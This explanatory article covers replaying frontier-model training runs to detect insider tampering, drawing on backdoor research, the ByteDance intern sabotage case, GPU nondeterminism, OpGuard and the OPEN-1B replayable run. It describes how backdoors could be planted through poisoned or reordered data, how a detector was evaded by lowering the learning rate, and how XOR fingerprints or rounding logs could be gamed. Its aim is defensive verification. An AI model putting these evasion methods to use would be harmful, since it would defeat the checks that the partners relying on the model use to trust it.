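# Repeating a training run to check a frontier AI model for tampering

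## What counts as tampering with a model in training, and what could repeating the run show?

Replaying a training run means repeating the computation that produced an AI model, using a saved record, and comparing the result with the original. Engineers do this to track down faults. It could also expose tampering, which here means any secret change to a model's data, code, computation or weights that the people building it did not agree to. This use matters most when the builders do not fully trust one another, for instance when several states jointly train a model that each intends to rely on.

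### How a large model is made

A large language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or fragment of a word that might come next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good.

Training starts with a huge collection of text and other data, which a program cuts into fragments, shuffles and groups into batches. At each step, the computer runs the model on one batch and measures the error of its predictions as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss (the gradient), and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for how governments could check one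 another's training runs, described large runs of that time as thousands or millions of these updates, performed on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months.

The rule that turns gradients into changes is the optimizer. Most optimizers in common use do not rely on the latest gradient alone. They keep running averages of earlier gradients for each weight, and these averages make up the optimizer state. Someone who has the weights but not the optimizer state cannot continue a run exactly as it would have gone. With $w$ for the weights, $s$ for the optimizer state, $b$ for the batch and $r$ for whatever random numbers the step uses, one step of training is

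$$(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = U(w_t, s_t, b_t, r_t)$$

where $U$ is the training code. Anyone who holds the same code, the same starting point, the same batches in the same order and the same random numbers can apply the rule again, and in principle will arrive at the same weights.

Training programs use random numbers for tasks such as setting the initial weights and shuffling the data. A program normally computes these numbers from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone repeating the run can reproduce the random numbers if the seed was saved.

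Chips fail during long runs, so engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, the optimizer state and anything else they need to resume from that point. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is called a segment. Checkpoints also let someone else start in the middle of a run and repeat one segment.

Developers train a model in two phases. The first, pretraining, uses a large, general collection of data to produce a base model that can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions. The second, post-training, turns the base model into a usable assistant or agent. It uses example answers written by people or other models, as well as reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text or actions (rollouts), a grader scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model therefore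 produces some of its own training data.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A partner can therefore publish the hash of a data set now, keep the data private, and hand it over a year later. Anyone with the file can then recompute the hash to confirm that the data hasn't changed. A hash published for this purpose is called a commitment. The check is strict, because two copies of a model that differ only in the last digit of one weight have unrelated hashes.

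### An insider in a joint project

Suppose three states build a model together. One supplies the data centre, another supplies much of the data, and all three send engineers. Each state plans to use the model inside its own government, including to write software. One engineer, acting alone or on their government's orders, wants the model to insert a security hole into the code it writes whenever a harmless-looking phrase appears in the request. The engineer has legitimate access to part of the system and needs the other partners to accept the finished model. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them. Shavit has companies and states in mind, but the description also fits this engineer.

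Testing the finished model is a weak defence against this sort of change. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a test without the trigger gives the same result as it would on an untampered model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) consider a customer who pays someone else to train an image classifier and accepts it only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on test images the customer has kept back. The attacker wants the model to reach that accuracy but to answer differently from an untampered one on any input that carries the trigger. Both aims proved easy to achieve together. One of their classifiers of American street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a special sticker on it, and backdoors of this type reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point. When they retrained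 a backdoored American model to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average, so further training by an honest party does not necessarily remove a backdoor.

Searching the finished model for an unknown backdoor is harder than testing its accuracy. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) still described it as a challenging problem. Existing detectors tend to rely on assumptions about what a trigger looks like. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a small alteration that makes the model assign images to one class, and Jia and colleagues evaded it by lowering the learning rate on the poisoned examples. These experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of possible answers. A language model accepts text of almost any length and can answer with almost anything, so the partners would have many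 more inputs and outputs to search.

### Where tampering enters

Jia and colleagues distinguish attackers who can alter only the training data from stronger ones who can also alter the training process. A finer division helps for a joint project, because the result of a replay depends on where the attacker made the change.

The *agreed inputs* are the data, its order, the settings and any weights that the run starts from. The engineer might slip poisoned documents into the collection before the partners take its hash. The order matters too. Jia and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers created a backdoor merely by rearranging clean training examples. A replay uses the files that the partners committed to, so it will reproduce the backdoor if the change was made before the commitment, but will give a different result if the engineer swapped the files afterwards.

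A few altered lines of code in the optimizer, or in the program that loads the data, can change what a model learns even if the data set is untouched. The replay will diverge from the original run if the record contains the clean code but the altered version ran. If the altered code was recorded, the replay repeats the alteration and matches.

An engineer with access to the machines could tamper with the computation while it runs, either by editing weights in memory between two steps or by interfering with the system software or chips underneath the training program. None of the files that the partners agreed on would contain the change, so a replay on clean machines should expose it, though a replay on the same compromised machines might not. Faulty hardware makes tampering harder to identify, because a chip can produce a wrong result without raising an error, and the effect may resemble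 a small deliberate edit.

After the last training step, the engineer can edit the file of finished weights or replace it. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to do this, setting the weights by hand. This is the easiest kind of tampering to catch. If the partners hash the weights as soon as training ends and compare that hash with the hash of the file they later receive, they will notice the change without repeating any training, provided that the engineer did not also control the hashing.

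Repeating the run can reveal differences between the record and what actually happened, but not tampering that was in the record from the start.

### The ByteDance case

Interference by insiders has already happened. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern who, it said, had "maliciously interfered" with model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024), published in Fortune, reported the dismissal and the company's denials. Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the incident involved 8,000 chips and losses in the millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" and said that its commercial projects and its own large models were not affected.

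ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern, angry over the allocation of resources, had tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 (TechNode, 2024). According to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, the first court to hear the case ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for a public apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

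The two sides disagree about most of what happened. The former intern admits using a program, written with GPT's help, to stop or freeze a colleague's jobs about five times in ten days. Former colleagues allege about four months of interference with two projects, one of them a large video-generation model called Goku. They say the Goku team spent May to July rereading logs and rerunning jobs on different machines as faults came and went. Somebody found the explanation by chance on 30 July, after noticing strange changes to the data-loading code on one machine.

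虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays the colleagues' allegation that the intern had tied the shuffling of the data to the current time. Each attempt would then have used a new order, and the team could not have reproduced the fault by rerunning the same data in the same order, as a fixed seed would have allowed. The allegation is unproven, and the former intern denies touching anyone's experiments except those of the one colleague.

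The admitted facts show that an insider with ordinary access could disrupt other people's training jobs, but the case does not show that anyone planted a hidden behaviour in a model that otherwise worked. Even the colleagues' version mainly describes sabotage that made runs stall or go wrong in ways people could see. If they are right, a skilled team needed months to find the cause of failures it already knew about, and a successful backdoor would have given it no failures to investigate. The clock trick, if it happened, would have stood out in a project that required every run to be repeatable, because a run that nobody could repeat would have been a reason to stop and search the code.

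### What repeating the run could show

A second party, meaning a partner or outside body that did not carry out the original run, can repeat the training in two ways. In a replay, it follows the training record step by step, with the same code, data order and seeds, and compares its weights with the recorded ones. In independent retraining, it trains its own model from the agreed recipe, without following the first run step by step.

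A replay allows a close numerical comparison with the original run. Ideally every bit matches, but small differences in arithmetic can make even untampered runs diverge, so a mismatch does not by itself prove tampering. Independent retraining does not allow this comparison, because a new seed alone is enough to produce different weights, so the two models have to be compared by their behavior. Its advantage is that the second model need not inherit everything in the first run's record. If the second party writes its own training code, a malicious line in the first party's code will not carry over, although poisoned documents in a shared data set still will.

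Experiments by Jia and colleagues give some support to the idea that repeating training can expose a backdoor nobody knows how to look for. They had several servers repeat short stretches of the same training and measured how far apart the resulting models were. Honest servers produced similar models. Servers that also taught the model a backdoor produced noticeably different ones, because learning two tasks changes the weights differently from learning one. When half of the servers were malicious and each inserted its own backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The method depends on some servers being honest and on the dishonest ones not colluding. Rival states in a joint project might be less likely to collude than cloud companies, but the experiments used far smaller models than such a project would build.

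Even a perfect match supports less than it may seem to, because it is easy to run together three separate claims:

1. These weights follow from this record.
2. This record is what the partners agreed.
3. What the partners agreed is harmless.

Repeating a training run directly tests only whether the recorded process produces the model's weights. Shavit proposes a verification scheme based on this test. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, while the chips occasionally log a copy of the weights held in their memory. The developer and an inspector then check together that retraining from the transcript would, with high probability, have produced the logged weights. Shavit also requires that no other valid transcript could have produced the same weights. Otherwise, a dishonest developer might present an innocent transcript for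 a model that was trained differently.

Establishing that link helps a good deal, because weights are very hard to inspect for hidden behaviour, whereas people can at least read and search data and code. Once the partners know that the weights came from the record, they can examine the record to learn something about the model.

A replay from the wrong files can match the first run perfectly, so the partners also need to check that the record is the one they agreed on. They compare the hashes of the recorded files with the commitments they made before the run, and they make sure that the second party works from its own copies, not from files supplied by the operator of the first run.

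Repeating the run cannot show whether the agreed files are harmless, because that depends on what they contain. Everyone may have approved poisoned data, or an insider may have carefully chosen a harmful seed or data order. In the three-state project, the engineer who got bad documents into the collection before anyone hashed it would have no reason to oppose a replay. The replay would match the original run, and the partners might then trust the model more than before.

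## Why do two honest runs differ, and can they be made identical on the same hardware?

An engineer who runs the same training program twice, with the same data, seed and machines, will often get two different sets of weights. Chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change between runs, so a mismatch does not by itself prove tampering. If the hardware, software and layout stay the same, developers can remove nearly all of this variation. Several already do, because it makes ordinary faults easier to find.

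### Rounding

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

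$$(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 \to 1.00 \qquad\qquad 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) \to 1.01$$

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. In that format, $(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8$ comes out as 0, while $10^8 - 10^8 + 10^{-6}$ gives the correct $10^{-6}$.

A single number in a gradient can be the sum of thousands of contributions, which can be added in a great many orders. If the chips always used the same order, they would make the same rounding errors each time, so rounding would not make a replay differ from the original run.

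### Where the differences come from

Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs), each of which has a hundred or more processors working at once. Several processors often contribute to the same number. This happens when the program calculates gradients by working backwards through attention, the operation that relates each piece of text to the others. The fastest method lets each processor add its contribution to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The instruction it uses, called an atomic addition, ensures that no contribution is lost but does not control the order. Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times and found that the largest deviation in the gradients averaged $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ or $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$, depending on the type of attention. When they fixed the order of the additions, the largest deviation was exactly zero.

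The program that performs an operation on the chip, called a kernel, can also differ between runs. Software libraries contain several kernels for the same matrix multiplication, and some training software times a few of them and keeps the fastest. If the machine is busy during the timing, the software may choose a different kernel. Different kernels add in different orders (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, *CertiSum*, 2026).

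The parallel layout, or how a run's work is divided among chips, matters for the same reason. Developers may give each chip different training examples, split a single matrix multiplication across several chips, or divide up a long text. Each chip then produces a partial sum, and changing how the work is split changes which numbers get added together first.

The chips still have to combine their partial sums, either by passing a running total around a ring or by merging the sums in a tree. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, picks a method based on the size of the message, the number of chips and the network connecting them. ByteDance engineers spent three days investigating a loss that drifted only on certain types of machine. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network layout on those machines had led NCCL to add the numbers in a different order.

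Random numbers are easier to control, but training uses them for more than setting the initial weights and shuffling the data. Many training programs randomly switch off parts of the model at each step, a technique called dropout. When training its V4 models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) randomly rounded some gradients up or down before sending them between chips, so an exact repeat would need the same random draws there too.

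Data loading can make two runs differ before any arithmetic starts. Several processes usually read and prepare examples in parallel, and a change in their number or timing can alter which examples go into which batch. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that keeps the overall batches identical when the number of GPUs changes, as long as the data recipe stays fixed.

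Two other causes are faults. A race is a software bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. Unlike a rounding difference, a corrupted number can be wrong by any amount.

### How a small difference grows

Each training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so an early difference feeds into everything that follows. For the simplest optimizer, which subtracts the gradient multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$, a small difference $\delta$ between two runs' weights changes approximately as

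$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ describes the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the weights move. In directions where the loss curves gently upwards, like a bowl, the difference shrinks. Where the loss curves downwards, or so steeply upwards that each step overshoots, the difference grows. If it grew by 1% per step in some direction, it would be about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

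A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, based on a score for each expert. If two experts have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model uses, so the calculation passes through different weights.

To measure how far runs could drift apart, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, changing its parallel layout every 40 steps, and compared its loss with that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the two losses matched exactly until the first layout change and differed from step 41 onwards. The gap reached 4.2% on educational web text and 3.0% on computer code. A control run that stopped and restarted at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run exactly, so restarting did not cause the difference.

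That is probably worse than in most large runs, because each change of layout introduced new differences and 4-bit arithmetic is unusually sensitive to them. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted words or word fragments changed in the 4-bit format as in a common 16-bit one.

The difference can start too small to notice. In one ByteDance job, a faulty run and a correct one had identical losses up to step 3,080, then differed by about 0.00001 at the next step. Over the next few hundred steps the gap grew to about 0.001, although the fault may have occurred more than once. On an ordinary loss chart, the two runs would have looked the same for most of those steps.

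Comparing only the final weights of two long runs is therefore a poor test of tampering unless every bit matches. Replaying a segment from a saved checkpoint works better, because the original and the replay start from the same weights and have less time to diverge.

### Fixing the order

Run-to-run determinism means getting the same bits every time on the same machines with the same software and layout. A fixed seed does not guarantee this because it controls the random numbers but not the order of additions. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, treats seeded runs and bitwise determinism as separate goals and says that seeding adds little overhead.

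Zhou and colleagues list the settings they fix before comparing two runs. Together with the kernel changes that DeepSeek describes, they amount to a procedure:

1. Save the seed and current state of every random number generator, and fix the order of the data.
2. Turn off automatic kernel selection, choose kernels that always add in the same order, and keep the number formats the same. NVIDIA's matrix library only gives repeatable results with the same software version, the same GPU design and the same number of processing units.
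3. Replace atomic additions with sums in a fixed order.
4. Fix the method, protocol and network layout that the chips use to combine partial sums, and the way the software groups gradients into messages.
5. Keep the parallel layout the same.
6. When restarting from a checkpoint, restore everything that affects later steps, including the optimizer state, the random number generators, the position in the data and the counters that control the learning rate.

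Leaving out one item can spoil the repeat. ByteDance engineers once took three days to work out why a job diverged as soon as it resumed from a checkpoint. Two variables had the same name, which had reset the optimizer's step counter to zero.

The third item takes the most programming. For attention, DeepSeek gives each processing unit its own space in memory. The units can finish in any order, but the program waits for all their results and then adds them in a fixed sequence. In DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts models, several chips could write to the same block of memory on another chip and had to coordinate their positions in it. The company now works out the order in advance and gives each sender a separate area. One small matrix multiplication has to be split up to run efficiently, so the program saves the result of each piece separately and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

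DeepSeek built these kernels for models close to the frontier in size. It trained the larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Google had earlier done something similar with PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion parameters. According to Zhou and colleagues, PaLM's training system could resume from any checkpoint and produce identical bits. This required tight control over all the hardware and software, which they consider rare outside such custom-built systems.

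Smaller teams can get closer to identical runs with existing settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for open-source AI software, explains how to repeat reinforcement learning experiments exactly. Users turn on the deterministic mode of Megatron-LM, an NVIDIA training library, make NCCL use a ring, set a fixed amount of working memory for the matrix library and uninstall one popular attention package. Zhou and colleagues also fix the working memory, but at a different value. Both values are meant to make runs repeatable, but runs that use different values may not match, so partners would have to agree on even such small details.

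### What determinism costs

Published figures for the slowdown vary widely, largely because they measure different things. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for Megatron Core, the central part of NVIDIA's training library, when it runs deterministically in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. At that rate, a 100-day run would take 102 days. The figure applies only to exact repeats of one configuration, not to other layouts or other makers' chips. DeepSeek calls the overhead of its own kernels minimal but gives no percentage.

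Qiang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a throughput loss of up to 37.9%, for one operation, the backward pass of the attention package FlashAttention-3. At that loss, the operation takes about 1.6 times as long. If it made up a tenth of each training step, the step would take about 6% longer. Most other operations lose little speed when made deterministic. Some never split a sum between processing units, and large matrix multiplications can usually keep the chip busy without doing so.

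Attention is slow because the processing units have to wait for one another. If they must add their contributions in numerical order, the fifth unit may finish its calculation and then sit idle until the first four have added theirs. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work to avoid this waiting. In one of their schedules, the first unit starts on the first block of the gradient, the second unit on the second block, and so on, and then each unit moves to the next block. Each block still receives its contributions in a fixed order, but the units work on different blocks at any given time.

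Qiang and colleagues use a simplified model of a GPU to predict how much time a better schedule could save. For the type of attention that most language models use, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones, they predict that the best schedule takes about half as long as the standard deterministic one. On real chips, the backward pass ran at most 1.28 times as fast. Signals between units take time, which the simplified model leaves out, and the more complicated schedule sometimes needs more fast memory than the chip has. Over a whole layer, including the forward pass, the gain averaged about 5%. The researchers, two of whom work at ByteDance, say this agrees with their internal experience of training on thousands of GPUs.

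Deterministic training may be slowed by much more than 2% for teams that rely on general-purpose software. Rhyner and colleagues timed their own 4-bit method on AMD chips against 16-bit training with and without PyTorch's deterministic mode. On the larger inputs, their method was at most 1.24 times as fast as ordinary 16-bit training, but up to 1.70 times as fast as the deterministic version, so deterministic mode must have made 16-bit training take at least 37% longer in at least one configuration. A joint project could probably get much closer to NVIDIA's figure, but it would need engineers who can rewrite the slow kernels.

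### OpGuard: finding the first bit that differs

Once honest runs match bit for bit, a mismatch can no longer be explained by normal variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance used this to build OpGuard, a debugging system. Engineers run a suspect training job and a reference job that should do the same arithmetic, and OpGuard finds the first operation where the results differ.

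A ByteDance training job shows why repeatable runs are needed. The company was training a model for text and images on about a thousand GPUs when the job went wrong after step 3,080 and set off an alert. Experts spent five days repeating experiments, changing settings and swapping kernels, without success. The cause was a seven-year-old race condition in a PyTorch kernel that occasionally corrupted a few numbers when certain rare patterns of text came up.

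OpGuard starts with a short trial run to find operations that both jobs contain, such as an attention block. This lets engineers compare jobs that use different low-level kernels, as long as each operation should give the same result in both. During the main run, a small extra kernel takes fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs. Afterwards, a matching program lines up the two lists of fingerprints, allowing for slight differences in the order of operations, and looks for the first pair that differs. It then compares the actual bytes to confirm the mismatch.

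OpGuard calculates the 32-bit fingerprint by cutting the data into 32-bit pieces and combining them with XOR, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if an odd number of the pieces have a 1 in that position. For example, with four-bit pieces, 0110 and 0011 give 0101. If a fault changes the second piece to 0010, the fingerprint becomes 0100. A single changed bit always alters the fingerprint, and a random corruption has about a one in four billion chance of going unnoticed.

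ByteDance engineers used OpGuard on 20 production failures, and it led them to the faulty operation every time. The table lists some of the cases for which Zhou and colleagues had reliable records.

| Fault | Search by hand | With OpGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty hardware flipped one bit | 14 days | 30 minutes |
| Race in a custom kernel | 8 days | 5 minutes |
| Race in the PyTorch kernel | 5 days | 15 minutes |
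| Network layout changed the order of addition | 3 days | 10 minutes |
| Optimizer counter reset on resuming | 3 days | 5 minutes |
| Mismatched setting in a mixture-of-experts model | 4 hours | 5 minutes |

OpGuard saves a lot of time, though this comparison somewhat overstates how much. The OpGuard times in the last column are engineers' estimates of how long it took to open the results, look at the first mismatch and confirm the cause, whereas the manual times start when a ticket was opened.

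Much of this success depends on determinism. When Zhou and colleagues stopped controlling the sources of variation and treated any difference below 0.00001 as noise, the system pinpointed only 10 of the 20 faults. With a threshold of 0.001, it pinpointed 7. TTrace, an earlier tool that also relies on thresholds, flagged 11 and missed faults that had corrupted only a few numbers.

OpGuard slows training by about 80 to 95% when it checks every operation. A lighter mode, which skips operations that engineers trust, slows it by 25 to 45%. A third mode checks only the data passing between chips and slows training by at most 1%, so ByteDance can leave it on during long runs to catch silent data corruption. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their paper, they had found 21 faulty machines this way. All 21 had passed their manufacturers' health checks before training began, and stress tests later confirmed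 the faults.

Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard for debugging and do not aim for complete determinism, which they think would add too much overhead in production and may be impossible. They fix the settings that legitimately vary but do not control the timing of custom kernels. If a kernel's result depends on timing, they want the comparison to expose it as a bug.

A project that needs to guard against insiders would have to change several parts of the system. XOR is not a cryptographic hash, and changes can cancel out. In the four-bit example, flipping the last bit of both pieces gives 0111 and 0010, which still combine to 0101. An engineer could edit a model's weights in matching pairs to keep their fingerprint the same. The edit would probably show up in later operations that use those weights, but only if the fingerprints were accurate, and someone who controls the machines might be able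 to falsify them. An insider could also hide tampering in the list of trusted operations or in the filters that engineers add for harmless mismatches.

Faulty hardware can make an honest run look suspicious. In one ByteDance incident, a failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a replay on 512, because the smaller group did not include the bad machine. A second party replaying a run in its own data centre would never have the original machines, so its replays would also miss such a fault. If several replays agreed with one another but not with the original, the second party would know that something missing from the record had affected the original run, but not whether a chip or a person was responsible. The partners would need to test the original machine to find out, so the operator should not be allowed to repair or scrap it until they have.

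## Can a run be replayed on another cluster or another maker's chips?

Suppose the state that runs the data centre in the three-state project offers to replay a segment for its partners. A replay on compromised machines may repeat the tampering, so the partners would learn more from a replay on machines they control. Those machines may use a newer type of chip or chips from another maker. A match would then be more convincing, because an insider who altered the arithmetic on one maker's chips would have to make the same alteration on the other's.

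Replaying a run on different chips requires cross-hardware reproducibility, meaning that the chips produce the same bits. Run-to-run determinism does not provide this, and ordinary software falls far short of it. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. With each maker's own library for 4-bit matrix multiplication, the two chips' losses differed starting at the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on educational web text, with a maximum of 13.3%, and 1.19% on computer code, with a maximum of 20.1%. Partners comparing two such runs could not tell a small act of tampering from the effect of changing chips.

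### Why a fixed order of addition is not enough

Modern GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. Each circuit multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds all the products in one operation. Programmers can fix the order of these operations but cannot control the rounding within each operation.

The makers do not document this rounding, so Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, worked it out for eleven NVIDIA GPUs by feeding them carefully chosen sums. To add the products, a tensor core lines them up and cuts off any digits that don't fit. For 16-bit inputs, the V100 from 2017 keeps 23 binary digits after the point, the later A100 keeps 24 and the H100 keeps 25. Adding 1 and two copies of $2^{-24}$ (about 0.00000006) therefore gives different answers:

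$$\text{V100: } 1 + 2^{-24} + 2^{-24} \to 1 \qquad\qquad \text{A100: } 1 + 2^{-24} + 2^{-24} \to 1 + 2^{-23}$$

The V100 drops both small numbers before doing the addition. All three numbers enter the circuit together, so there is no order for a programmer to set.

Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) found in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that AMD's MI300 chips round the final result to the nearest available number, whereas NVIDIA's cut off the extra digits when they produce a 32-bit result. With a third copy of $2^{-24}$ in the sum, the A100 still gives $1 + 2^{-23}$, but an MI300 rounds up to $1 + 2^{-22}$. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software settings cannot make these circuits produce the same results across devices.

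Two generations of one maker's chips sometimes produce the same results. The H100 and the newer B200 behave identically on 16-bit inputs, but on 8-bit inputs the H100's dedicated circuit keeps only 13 digits after the point, while the B200's keeps 25. Both chips also have an instruction that first converts 8-bit numbers to 16 bits, and its results follow the same rules on each. A second party with B200s might therefore be able to match an H100 run, but only if the project had chosen its number formats and instructions with this in mind.

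Chips also differ in how they combine a multiplication with an addition. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and calculate $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$. The exact product is 1.0201. A chip that rounds only after the subtraction gets 0.0001, but one that first rounds the product to 1.02 gets 0. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, make this choice differently for different chips.

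Very small numbers cause another mismatch. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, point out that Apple's GPUs treat numbers below a certain size as zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. In 16-bit matrix multiplication, AMD's MI210 and MI250 set these numbers to zero, but the AMD generations before and after them do not. Random numbers also differ, because each maker's generator turns the same seed into a different sequence.

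Two clusters with identical chips can still produce different results if they run different software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that two versions of a kernel can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different bits. NVIDIA's matrix library is closed, and its documentation does not fully describe the order in which it adds numbers. Yang and colleagues reconstructed that order and wrote their own kernels, which matched the library bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, apart from a bug they found in the library. They also built two programs, one for NVIDIA code and one for AMD code, that check whether two compiled kernels will always give the same bits. These tools could help partners who use the same maker's chips, but they do not remove the differences between AMD and NVIDIA circuits.

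### Logging the rounding decisions

Researchers have tried three ways around these differences. An early method lets the chips disagree slightly and records enough about the original run to correct the disagreement. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, start from the observation that rounding differences first appear in the last few digits. Their method calculates with more digits than the model needs and regularly rounds the extra ones away:

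1. Both parties calculate in a 64-bit format. After each layer of the model, they round the results to 32 bits.
2. The results from the two chips nearly always round to the same number. Occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a midpoint. If one chip has 0.12499 and the other has 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13.
3. The original trainer logs whether it rounded such a number up or down.
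4. The second party checks its own rounding against the log and follows the log if they differ. In this example, it would also use 0.12.

If a number is not close to a midpoint, the log marks it as one the second party should round without copying the trainer's rounding direction, because copying could introduce an error. Suppose the trainer has 0.12999 and the second party has 0.13001. Both should round to 0.13. The trainer rounds up to reach 0.13, but the second party would get 0.14 if it also rounded up.

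Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU, and the trainer and second party got identical weights in every pairing. The second party had to correct at most about 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with logging, and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long when following the log.

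The size of the log is the main obstacle. The trainer cannot tell which few roundings the second party will need, so it makes an entry for every rounded number. For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step after compression, although each step used only 512 tokens. At the same rate, a run on 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes, and a larger model would have more numbers to log for each token. Srivastava and colleagues did not test chips from a second maker and left training across several GPUs to future work. Their method also calculates in 64 bits, while developers increasingly use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers in large-scale training to save time and memory.

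A dishonest trainer could try to exploit the log. If the second party's results were close to a midpoint $n$ times, the trainer could choose among $2^n$ sets of rounding decisions and pick the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a backdoor of its choice this way, because all these models come from the agreed data and settings. They also found that the choice of GPU changes a model less than the order of the training data does, but this is only partly reassuring because attackers have created backdoors just by choosing the order of clean data. Srivastava and colleagues leave the question open.

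### One rule for every operation

Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on a network of computers whose owners need not trust one another, tries to prevent the disagreement altogether. Its software library, RepOps, has one rule for each operation, which applies on every chip it supports:

- Additions always happen in the same order.
- A multiplication and the addition that follows it always round separately.
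- Very small numbers always become zero, because Apple's GPUs already work that way.
- To take an average, the program always multiplies by a fraction it has worked out in advance, because NVIDIA's software and ordinary processors handle division differently.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so it does not matter how the chips share the work.

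RepOps runs on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on ordinary processors, but its rules do not change the rounding inside a tensor core. Gensyn mostly avoided that problem in its largest training run by rounding the inputs of most matrix multiplications to 8-bit whole numbers and adding the products as 32-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding as long as the total fits in 32 bits, so the circuit's design does not affect the answer.

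A similar library, RepDL, rounds the result of each basic operation to the nearest number the computer can represent, and keeps the order of calculation the same on every machine. Yang and colleagues say it keeps training identical across machines, but Rhyner and colleagues list its guarantee across different hardware as partial or only argued for. They also note that its creators report no speed figures.

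### OPEN-1B, a model whose training outsiders can check

In September 2026 Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model that it trained with RepOps so that outsiders could check the run. The model has 1.61 billion parameters. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s in six machines. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training. Gensyn published the training data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a program for replaying the steps.

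Replaying a step on another machine requires the same batch, even if that machine has fewer GPUs. Gensyn's program therefore builds one fixed sequence of text that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. It cuts the sequence into numbered pieces and assigns them to the GPUs in turn. With 48 GPUs, piece 20 goes to GPU 20 (counting from zero), and with eight GPUs it goes to GPU 4. Either way, the model sees that piece in the same training step.

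A single device can then repeat the work of the whole cluster:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from just before the step and rebuilds the batch.
2. It calculates the gradient that the first GPU in the first machine contributed.
3. It does the same for that machine's other seven GPUs, adding each gradient to a running total in a fixed order.
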